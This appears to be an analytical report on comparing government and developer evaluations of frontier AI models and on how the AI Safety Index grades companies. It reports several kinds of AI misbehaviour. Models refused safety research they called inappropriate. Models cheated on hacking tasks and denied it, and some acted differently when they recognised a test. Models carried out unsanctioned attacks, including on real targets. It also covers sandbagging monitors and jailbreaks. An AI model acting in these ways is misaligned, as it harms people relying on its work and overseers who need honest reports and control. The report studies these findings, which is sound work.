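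In this simulation, 29.2% is the share of runs that ended in a completed attack, excluding unfinished attempts. If the runs were independent, ten of them would produce at least one attack 97% of the time with Astra and 48% of the time with Sol. An organisation that runs thousands of agents on similar tasks, without supervision or filters, should therefore expect attacks from either model.

The 29.2% rate is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it can't be used to predict how often Astra will attack someone in ordinary use. AISI chose a situation in which the behaviour was likely to appear, customers' versions of the model have filters designed to block it, and most users never give a model a hacking task.

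Even the ranking of the models can change with the setting. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office work and found it significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions. In another simulation, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks (about six per 10,000), compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday work but worse when a difficult hacking task gives it a reason to break the rules.

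AISI says only that the behaviour might carry over to the real world, citing its own review of the runs and earlier incidents. The July runs support this view because other models did much the same thing to real targets, though again with their filters off.

### Too little elicitation

A capability score depends partly on how much effort the evaluators put in. AISI once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a leading model for hacking tasks. This raised the success rate by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic set-up to reach a 25% success rate.

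AISI cannot do this for every model. It often cannot retrain a model for the test, and it does not always build special tools or use as much computing power as it could. The Trends Report therefore probably understates what models can do. In a later study, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power also changes how fast the leading models appear to be improving.

Uneven elicitation can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.8 points on expert hacking tasks, a gap far smaller than the improvement AISI had gained from two weeks of work on a single model. A set-up that happened to suit GPT-5.5 slightly better could explain the whole difference.

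### What three successes in ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed exactly three times in ten only 27% of the time. The range of plausible rates excludes those at which three successes would be surprising. The chance of three or more successes is only 2.5% at a true rate of 6.7%, as is the chance of three or fewer at 65%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. The table applies the same method to other results.

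| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do not show that either model is better. Two models with the same true success rate of 25% would get different success counts in about four out of five such comparisons. If a rating gave Anthropic and OpenAI different marks on this basis, the difference would mostly reflect luck.

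The Zero Energy results are much clearer. Suppose AISI had given GPT-5.6 Sol only three attempts and all had failed, compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes. If the models were equally able, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's is only 1 in 455.

More attempts would narrow the intervals. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would run from 21% to 40%. At the median price, 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, which a government may be able to afford. The developer's limits on time and usage may be a bigger obstacle. AISI has also released a tool that saves effort by continuing a test only where the result is still uncertain.

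Repeating an attack on one network does not show how a model would do on another, because a single range is only one task. For the large sets of tasks in the Trends Report, AISI usually runs each task ten times, calculates a success rate for each, and bases the margin of error on how much those rates vary between tasks. That margin gives some idea of how the model would do on similar tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

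AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. The search covered only what the models wrote, and it found no reasoning about doing badly on purpose. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

AISI has also tested methods for detecting sandbagging by instructing models to underperform and checking whether the methods caught them. In one method, an automated monitor reads the model's answers and reasoning. Another looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the internal method worked well at all levels of difficulty, but the monitor got worse as tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools. Models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can have trouble telling these from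 deliberate failures.

In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test systems had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite precautions against this. A model with this information might guess much about what its examiners wanted to see.

A model noticing that it is being tested does not always spoil the result. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI measures both only in the model's written reasoning.

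AISI names the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of the GPT-6 Astra test. The 29.2% rate could be too low if the model suspected an examiner was watching and behaved better than usual, or too high if it believed nothing was real and attacked more freely because it saw no one to harm. AISI faces the same uncertainty about the July runs, since it cannot tell when Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real.

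### Cheating

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. In July 2026, AISI published a study of five models on hacking tasks with clear rules and an intended route to the answer. All five cheated in some runs, either by taking a shortcut or by breaking an explicit rule. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

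GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among OpenAI's three models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not.

If evaluators count a cheated run as a success, they overstate the skill the task is meant to measure. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half when its staff excluded such runs. Excluding every cheated run can also be misleading, because criminals would break the rules too. A shortcut that would work on a real network is evidence of a dangerous ability, whereas one that exploits a scoring mistake may have no use outside the test. AISI can tell the two apart only by reading the records of what the model did, which takes far longer than counting flags.

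## Comparing a developer's report with a government evaluation of the same model

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 passed 93% of OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. The same system card includes AISI's result on a different simulated attack, which was one success in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would have passed AISI's test too under OpenAI's rule, so the two results don't contradict each other. Readers comparing a developer's results with a government evaluator's should check that both tested the same version, put similar effort into elicitation, set similar tasks and measured success in the same way.

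### Matching the tests first

The first thing to compare is the model version, because a later checkpoint can be noticeably stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished the cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the checkpoint AISI had tested first. That difference could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. A system card and a government report can both use the name "Mythos Preview" but describe different checkpoints.

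Elicitation can differ even within one institute. AISI has tested GPT-5.5 with limits of 2.5 million, 50 million and 100 million tokens per task. It uses the lowest limit to compare models over time but acknowledges that this understates what they can do. At that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tests on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The number of runs matters too. In its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI used up to 100 million tokens per run and ran that model about ten times, but some older models only five times.

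Tests with the same name may contain very different tasks. OpenAI and CAISI both use capture-the-flag exercises like those in CTF-Archive-Diamond. OpenAI chose public challenges that its own expert judged to be of professional standard, while CAISI drew its exercises from a platform built at Arizona State University.

The measure can make the largest difference. Many evaluators report "pass@k", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

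pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves an exercise 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@12 of 98.6%. OpenAI uses pass@12 for its capture-the-flag exercises, so a model can get a near-perfect score on them even if individual attempts often fail.

Readers can't use the formula to convert between pass@1 and pass@5 when the scores are averages over many tasks. In the GPT-5.5 card, AISI's results for expert hacking tasks are 66.7% for pass@1 and 90.5% for pass@5. If GPT-5.5 had a two-in-three chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@5 would be 99.6%. The reported 90.5% is lower because GPT-5.5 solved some tasks nearly always and others rarely or never.

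When these details don't match, each evaluator's comparison with an older model is often more useful than its headline score. Each evaluator has usually tested the older and newer models the same way, so readers can at least check whether the developer and the government found a change in the same direction.

### GPT-5.5 on hacking

The card contains no score from CAISI. The centre published its own figure for GPT-5.5 in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it used the OpenAI model for comparison.

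| | OpenAI's network scenarios | AISI's The Last Ones | CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Not specified | Launch checkpoint and reduced-refusal version | Not specified |
| Limit per attempt | Not specified | 100 million tokens | 1 million weighted tokens |
| Tasks | 15 scenarios | One 32-step attack | 285 exercises |
| Measure | At least one success in 16 trials | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Share of exercises solved |
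| GPT-5.5 | 14 of 15 | 1 of 10 in the card; 3 of 10 in AISI's May post | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 15 | Never completed it | No result |

The three scores for GPT-5.5 are not comparable, but the evaluators agree that it hacks better than earlier OpenAI models. They differ on how much better. AISI measured a pass@1 of 66.7% on expert tasks, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4, with margins of error of 16 to 19 points. CAISI also had specialists question the model by hand, who saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex. Both findings can be right, because a higher success rate on set exercises does not necessarily make a model much more useful to a specialist.

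AISI's figures also changed after OpenAI published the card. The card ranks GPT-5.5 second on expert tasks by pass@1, but the 71.4% in AISI's post puts it first. AISI's May post also gives a higher count of complete attacks on The Last Ones than the card does. The post gives no reason for the change, but chance could easily explain it. If a model's true success rate is 20%, two batches of ten attempts will differ by two or more successes about 39% of the time. The difference is therefore not evidence that OpenAI understated the result. Readers should cite AISI's latest figure with its date.

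AISI's test cannot show whether OpenAI was right to class GPT-5.5 below Critical. That level involves attacks on hardened systems, whereas AISI built its ranges around common weaknesses such as unpatched software. OpenAI relied mainly on its own test, VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 searched browsers and other widely used software for flaws over several days. The model found credible flaws but never produced a complete working exploit. The card includes no comparable government result.

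AISI's test had no active defences, but one of OpenAI's scenarios requires the model to discover a network's detection rules and evade them. GPT-5.5 passed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex failed. But a pass requires only one success in 16 trials, and a real security team might catch an attacker during the failed attempts.

### GPT-5.5 on biology and safeguards

OpenAI ran seven biology tests on GPT-5.5. The model beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored below the experts' consensus score of 54% on correcting published laboratory protocols and below the experts' 80% on a test of practical knowledge. Refusals could have caused some of the low scores on the practical knowledge test, so OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct.

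CAISI tested a launch checkpoint of GPT-5.5 and a reduced-refusal version on biology. It found no broad increase over a version of GPT-5 trained to help without refusing, but GPT-5.5 could still be quite dangerous even if it is no more dangerous than GPT-5. OpenAI itself classes GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry.

SecureBio's conclusion sounds more worrying than CAISI's. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored all its human experts on tests of biological knowledge, and judged that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remains a critical concern. But SecureBio compared the model with people and with other companies' models, while CAISI compared it with an older OpenAI model. The card does not include CAISI's tasks or scores, so readers cannot tell whether the two evaluators would disagree about the same question.

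OpenAI says in the safeguards section that its final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from "these campaigns", a set of attacks by outside experts. It is easy to miss that these campaigns did not include AISI's universal jailbreak. AISI also could not check the final version, so the public has OpenAI's statement that the launch safeguards worked, but no government confirmation.

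### Claude Opus 4.7

In the announcement quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview and said it had experimented with selectively reducing these skills during training. Opus 4.7 scored 20 points below Mythos Preview on AISI's expert hacking tasks, which fits Anthropic's ranking. Both scores come from the same tasks, so the main doubt is whether the checkpoint AISI tested matched the model Anthropic released.

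AISI cannot tell from these scores whether the selective reduction worked. A model may score lower because its developer suppressed certain skills or because the model never learned them. Anthropic can judge this much better because it can compare versions trained with and without the change. The cause of a lower score matters for safety because an attacker who stole the model might be able to restore suppressed skills by retraining it.

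*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's system card, concludes that Opus 4.7's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI's result for Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones cannot confirm this, because Opus 4.7's score comes from short exercises and the comparison requires results for both models on the same test.

Customers may not be able to use the skills that AISI measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Anthropic automatically blocks high-risk hacking requests, and that security professionals can apply to a verification programme for legitimate work.

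An institute's full text on alignment can contain qualifications that a short summary would leave out. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) covers an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, along with Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. AISI had each model work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, watched for sabotage of safety research, and found none.

"No sabotage" is an accurate but incomplete summary of AISI's results. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, which would matter to a company relying on them for that research. When asked, both could also tell the sabotage tests from real use, so they might have behaved better because they recognised a test. AISI concluded only that it had initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 covers AISI's testing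 in about one page.

The same details matter when reading Anthropic's summary for Opus 4.7, especially how often the model refused and whether it recognised the test. AISI's July study of cheating can also help, although a model that cheats on hacking tasks will not necessarily sabotage research.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released about two months before it. CAISI placed the model near GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The choice of tasks most likely explains the difference. DeepSeek had published the model's weights and CAISI had checked its configuration, so a different version of the model or a faulty set-up is an unlikely cause.

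CAISI's score table allows a fairly direct check against Opus 4.6 but doesn't include GPT-5.4. The first column below gives V4 Pro's lead or deficit against Opus 4.6 in percentage points. The second does the same for GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI rated well below Opus 4.6 overall.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro compared with Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | −17 | No result |
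| PortBench (software) | −16 | −19 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | −14 | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | −5 | −6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | −1 | −4 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | +1 | −2 |
| FrontierScience (science) | +2 | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | +2 | −2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +5 | −2 |

If each of CAISI's five areas counts equally, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 7.7 points. The first three tests, none of which DeepSeek's report included, account for all of that gap, and the differences on the other six roughly cancel out. CAISI calculates the lag from ability scores rather than these averages, so this breakdown doesn't show what the lag would have been without those three tests.

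This doesn't show that DeepSeek hid bad results. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, for instance, because it is private, and CAISI also chose which tests to run.

On the six tests where V4 Pro appears to match or nearly match Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini also scores within six points of Opus 4.6. Yet by CAISI's ability scores, Opus 4.6 has about four times GPT-5.4 mini's odds of solving a given task. These tests therefore cannot establish that V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are equally able, and scores on several of them are close to the maximum. DeepSeek's claim is reasonable for competition mathematics and science questions, but CAISI's placing is better supported as a judgement of overall ability.

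Comparing one model's score from DeepSeek with another's from CAISI can also be misleading. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token limits. Comparing DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro with CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 could therefore show a lead that neither evaluator found.

### What each kind of report covers

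Developers report on more kinds of harm than the government bodies do. The table compares OpenAI's own tests in the GPT-5.5 card with government findings on GPT-5.5 and on DeepSeek's models.

| Subject | OpenAI's own tests | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Exercises, simulated networks and real software | Exercises, simulated networks and questioning by specialists |
| Biology | Laboratory knowledge, protein and DNA design | National security scenarios (CAISI) |
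| AI self-improvement | Research and engineering tasks from inside OpenAI | No direct test |
| Resistance to misuse | Refusals, jailbreaks and monitoring | Jailbreaks (both); hijacking of agents (CAISI) |
| Unwanted behaviour | Deception and actions in internal coding work | Cheating and unsanctioned attacks (AISI) |
| Mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance | Simulated conversations | No result |
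| Medical answers, factual errors and bias | Tested | No result |
| Political censorship | Not tested | Chinese Communist Party narratives (CAISI) |
| Price and adoption | Not compared | DeepSeek and American models (CAISI) |
| Thresholds for release | Set by OpenAI | None published |

The government findings cover little of the harm to ordinary users, although NIST mentions possible risks to consumers from DeepSeek's security weaknesses and censorship. OpenAI's card covers more. In conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad answers, 93.7% of GPT-5.5's messages about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4. The card does not explain the drop, and it includes no AISI or CAISI result that readers could use to check the figure.

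These tests still measure the model's replies rather than their effects on people. A reply that complies with OpenAI's policy can leave a lonely user more dependent on the model. Measuring these effects would require following real users over time, and the card contains no study that does so.

OpenAI set a high threshold for concern in its biochemistry test, as it did for protein binding. It decided in advance to investigate if GPT-5.5's score rose by 30 points over GPT-5.4's 31%, which would have almost doubled it. The score rose by 1.35 points, and even GPT-5.5 Pro's rose by only 8.3.

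Government bodies test for a narrower set of risks than developers do, but they can draw on classified knowledge and apply one method to several companies. Developers' own tests are often useless for comparing companies. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five hacking evaluations, and OpenAI's own four tests of GPT-5.5 include none of them. OpenAI's card does include results from one of the five, CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular ran. GPT-5.5 solved seven of the benchmark's 11 challenges at least once but succeeded in only 26% of attempts, so a fair comparison would have to use the same measure for Opus 5. AISI has tested models from both companies on its own cyber ranges, so its results are a better starting point.

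### When the developer's report is the better evidence

A self-report is usually better evidence about how people use a model. OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. From these, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI calls the method experimental and admits significant bias in some estimates, but AISI and CAISI would need the company's data to attempt anything similar.

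The developer also knows more about training and internal use. Only someone who had seen the training records could confirm that Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills, or that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking. Outsiders also cannot easily verify OpenAI's account of its replays of internal coding work. Such accounts are better treated as claims by a well-informed party with an interest in the outcome.

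The fall in OpenAI's self-harm score is also fairly credible, because the company had little to gain from publishing it. The reassuring biochemistry result is weaker evidence, because OpenAI also chose the threshold.

The developer's test may also be the more informative one. OpenAI's 15 network scenarios cover more kinds of attack than AISI's single corporate network, and failure in all 16 trials of a scenario is stronger evidence that a model can't complete it than failure in ten. OpenAI's test is probably the better guide to whether GPT-5.5 can attack many types of network, despite its generous definition of a pass.

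### Government results that appear only in a system card

A government result that appears only in a developer's card is independent evidence in one respect, because the government designed and ran the test. But the developer publishes it, and OpenAI has the final say over what its card contains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, for example, gives CAISI's biology result in one sentence, with no score, number of tasks or margin of error. Readers have to trust both CAISI's testing and OpenAI's choice of which findings to include.

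A government finding that appears only in a developer's card should therefore count for more than an ordinary self-report and less than a government publication. It is more credible if the card gives enough detail to check. OpenAI's account of AISI's hacking tests, for example, includes the number of attempts, token limits and margins of error. The finding gains further credibility if the institute later publishes it too. The card for GPT-5.6 also covers AISI's tests of alignment and of monitorability, meaning how well others can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Judging by the contents list, the section on alignment tests is about one page long. Because these findings depend heavily on the scenario and the instructions, readers should look for AISI's own text before relying on such a short summary.

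Governments also publish self-reports when they investigate their own mistakes. AISI (2026) investigated Mythos 5's behaviour in the July incident, when an AISI test let models reach the live internet, and published the results in November. AISI found that Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated, and that other models made the same kind of unsanctioned attack in similar scenarios. The second finding makes it harder to treat the attack as Anthropic's problem alone. But AISI designed the test that went wrong, so it has an interest in how much of the blame falls on the model. An outside evaluator could usefully repeat the work.

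## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into company grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. The seven experts who gave OpenAI a C in the summer 2026 index also received information about AISI's and CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5. It mainly showed that OpenAI lets outsiders examine its models and included little about what the outsiders found. To judge what a C means, a reader has to trace how the experts turn evidence from the companies' documents into letter grades and how those grades are averaged.

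### Companies, indicators and evidence

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

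The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for handling severe risks |
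| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

Thirty-five of the indicators come from the Winter 2025 edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, both belong to Current Harms. The four indicators on safety frameworks follow a scheme from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates such frameworks.

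The evidence runs to 3 June 2026. Most of it comes from the companies' own publications, such as system cards, policies and research papers, and the rest from news reports and outside benchmarks. The institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing, and only six concern outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition.

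Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, partly because their government sets more of the rules. The institute therefore gave the experts a summary of Chinese law for each domain, so that they wouldn't read every missing document as neglect. Some entries also depend directly on these rules. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a "yes" for watermarking (marking content as AI-made) because a national standard requires it.

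### How the experts grade

The seven reviewers are volunteers from universities and nonprofits. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a founding research director of AISI. Each reviewer received grading sheets with the evidence on each company, and gave every company a letter grade in each domain that reviewer was assigned. No reviewer had to grade all six domains.

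The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can treat outside testing as the most important part of Risk Assessment while another hardly counts it. The sheets define each grade in absolute terms, so every company could in principle get an A or an F. In Risk Assessment, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and a B means robust assessments with limited outside review.

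These descriptions mix the quality of a company's testing with the danger of its models. An A in Risk Assessment requires excellent, independently reviewed tests and no potential for serious harm. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as High in hacking and biology, so the company could not easily meet that description however well it tested the model. Taken literally, the scale could penalise a company for finding a real danger through careful testing, although reviewers are free to read it more generously.

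The institute averages the reviewers' letter grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, a governance indicator would count two and a half times as much as an information-sharing indicator.

### The grades

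| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
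| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table and in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, but a C+ in one sentence of the full report. The C is almost certainly the intended grade, because the table marks OpenAI as having fallen from the C+ it received in Winter 2025.

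The Existential Safety domain lowers every leading company's average. Without it, Anthropic's score would be between 2.85 and 2.93, a B−, and OpenAI would have a C+. The exact figures depend on domain scores that the institute does not publish. Someone choosing a supplier may care little about a company's plans for AI that exceeds human ability, while someone worried about losing control of such systems may think a sixth of the total is far too little.

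### Why the letters do not add up to the score

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, an A− 3.7 and a B+ 3.3, and the lower letters follow the same pattern down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. On that scale, Anthropic's six letters average:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The institute averaged the numeric domain scores to get the published score of 2.66. The letter grades in the table are less precise than those scores. For instance, a domain score of 2.6 appears as a C+, which converts back to only 2.3.

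The institute seems to round every score down to the next letter grade. All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the companies' letter grades, whereas ordinary rounding would push some averages up and others down. The overall grades clearly follow this rule. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B− (2.7).

| Company | Average of the six letters | Published score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest letter |
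|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

Two of the edition's most quotable findings depend on rounding grades down, a legitimate rule that many schools use. With ordinary rounding, the same reviewers' judgments would have given Anthropic a grade above C+, and only Mistral would have failed.

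Small disagreements between reviewers can also change a grade. If one of three reviewers in a domain raised a company's grade by a full letter, the domain score would rise by 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.06, enough to lift Anthropic to a B−, OpenAI to a C+ or xAI to a D−. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not say how many reviewers graded each domain, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. They can be fairly confident that Anthropic did better than Meta, which is more than a full point behind, but the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to show which did better.

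OpenAI's fall since the winter may also be tiny. A C+ requires a score of 2.30, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Robert Trager of Oxford University joined the panel between the two editions, and a different mix of reviewers could easily move a score by that much.

### Where government tests enter

Government tests appear in two parts of the Risk Assessment sheets. The first is the indicator on dangerous capability evaluations, which summarises how each company tested its main model. For GPT-5.5, the sheets list CAISI as an outside evaluator in biology, and both CAISI and AISI in hacking. They give the token limits for AISI's simulated attacks but not the outcome. For Claude Opus 4.7, they include a result in shorthand, which appears to mean that the model completed about five hours' worth of an AISI range that would take a person more than ten hours.

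The indicator on outside testing before release covers the same evaluators and describes their access, payment and right to publish. A government test counts here as a sign of the company's openness. A reviewer can learn that AISI saw prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, but the Risk Assessment and Current Harms sheets omit the universal jailbreak that AISI then found.

The institute took nearly all of this from system cards and survey answers. Its staff preferred primary sources from companies to secondary reporting. That rule is sensible for a company's own policies, but for a government test, the evaluator's publication is a more direct source than the developer's summary. AISI had published its findings on GPT-5.5 before the evidence cutoff, and it reported a higher count of complete simulated attacks than OpenAI's system card did. Reviewers who relied on the sheets would not have seen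 either count.

Google DeepMind's sheet lists Apollo Research and two security companies, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but no government tester. The company still received the same C+ in Risk Assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI.

The shared C+ partly hides real differences between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The grade covers every score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and the institute describes OpenAI as in the lead and Google DeepMind as slightly behind. Google DeepMind also had its own strengths, such as a study with human participants that measured how well Gemini could change people's beliefs. OpenAI's card has nothing on manipulation. A reviewer could reasonably decide that this study made up for Google DeepMind having no government tester.

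Government testing has little effect on a company's grade. If reviewers weighted the six Risk Assessment indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on outside testing would raise a company's overall score by 0.11, which is too little to account for OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind. Government testing is only part of that indicator, which also counts testing by private groups.

Some of the reviewers' criticisms also don't apply well to government testers. The institute reports that payment from developers limits the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But OpenAI reported no financial ties to AISI or CAISI, so in its case the criticism applies only to private testers. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint", although AISI had tested Opus 4.7 for hacking and misalignment. The reviewer may have meant the number of testers, since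 Anthropic's sheet lists only AISI and OpenAI's lists several.

On two of the six indicators, all nine companies did equally badly. None of their main models had been tested in a controlled trial of how much the model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had taken part in such trials with earlier models. And no company hired independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. AISI's tests do not meet this second indicator, because AISI runs its own tests rather than checking the developer's. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will have a narrower task, checking whether developers followed their published safety frameworks.

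### Current Harms without government evaluations

Government findings about how well safeguards work would fit most naturally in Current Harms, which covers how models and their protections perform in practice. The sheets for this domain contain no evaluation by AISI or CAISI. They do report that a Chinese cybersecurity centre accused Z.ai's chatbot of collecting more personal data than users had agreed to, and that American officials accuse DeepSeek of helping China's military.

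DeepSeek's entry is the most surprising, because it doesn't mention CAISI's September 2025 finding that a common jailbreak defeated one of the company's models. That model was older than V4, the one the index grades, and CAISI's later report on V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. This may be why the institute left out the jailbreak result. But its list of DeepSeek's incidents includes a database leak that predates the result, so the institute did not exclude evidence just for being old.

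The institute used four sets of outside benchmarks instead. Two come from Stanford University, one from a group of research institutions and one from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | TrustLLM (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
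| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max preview (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

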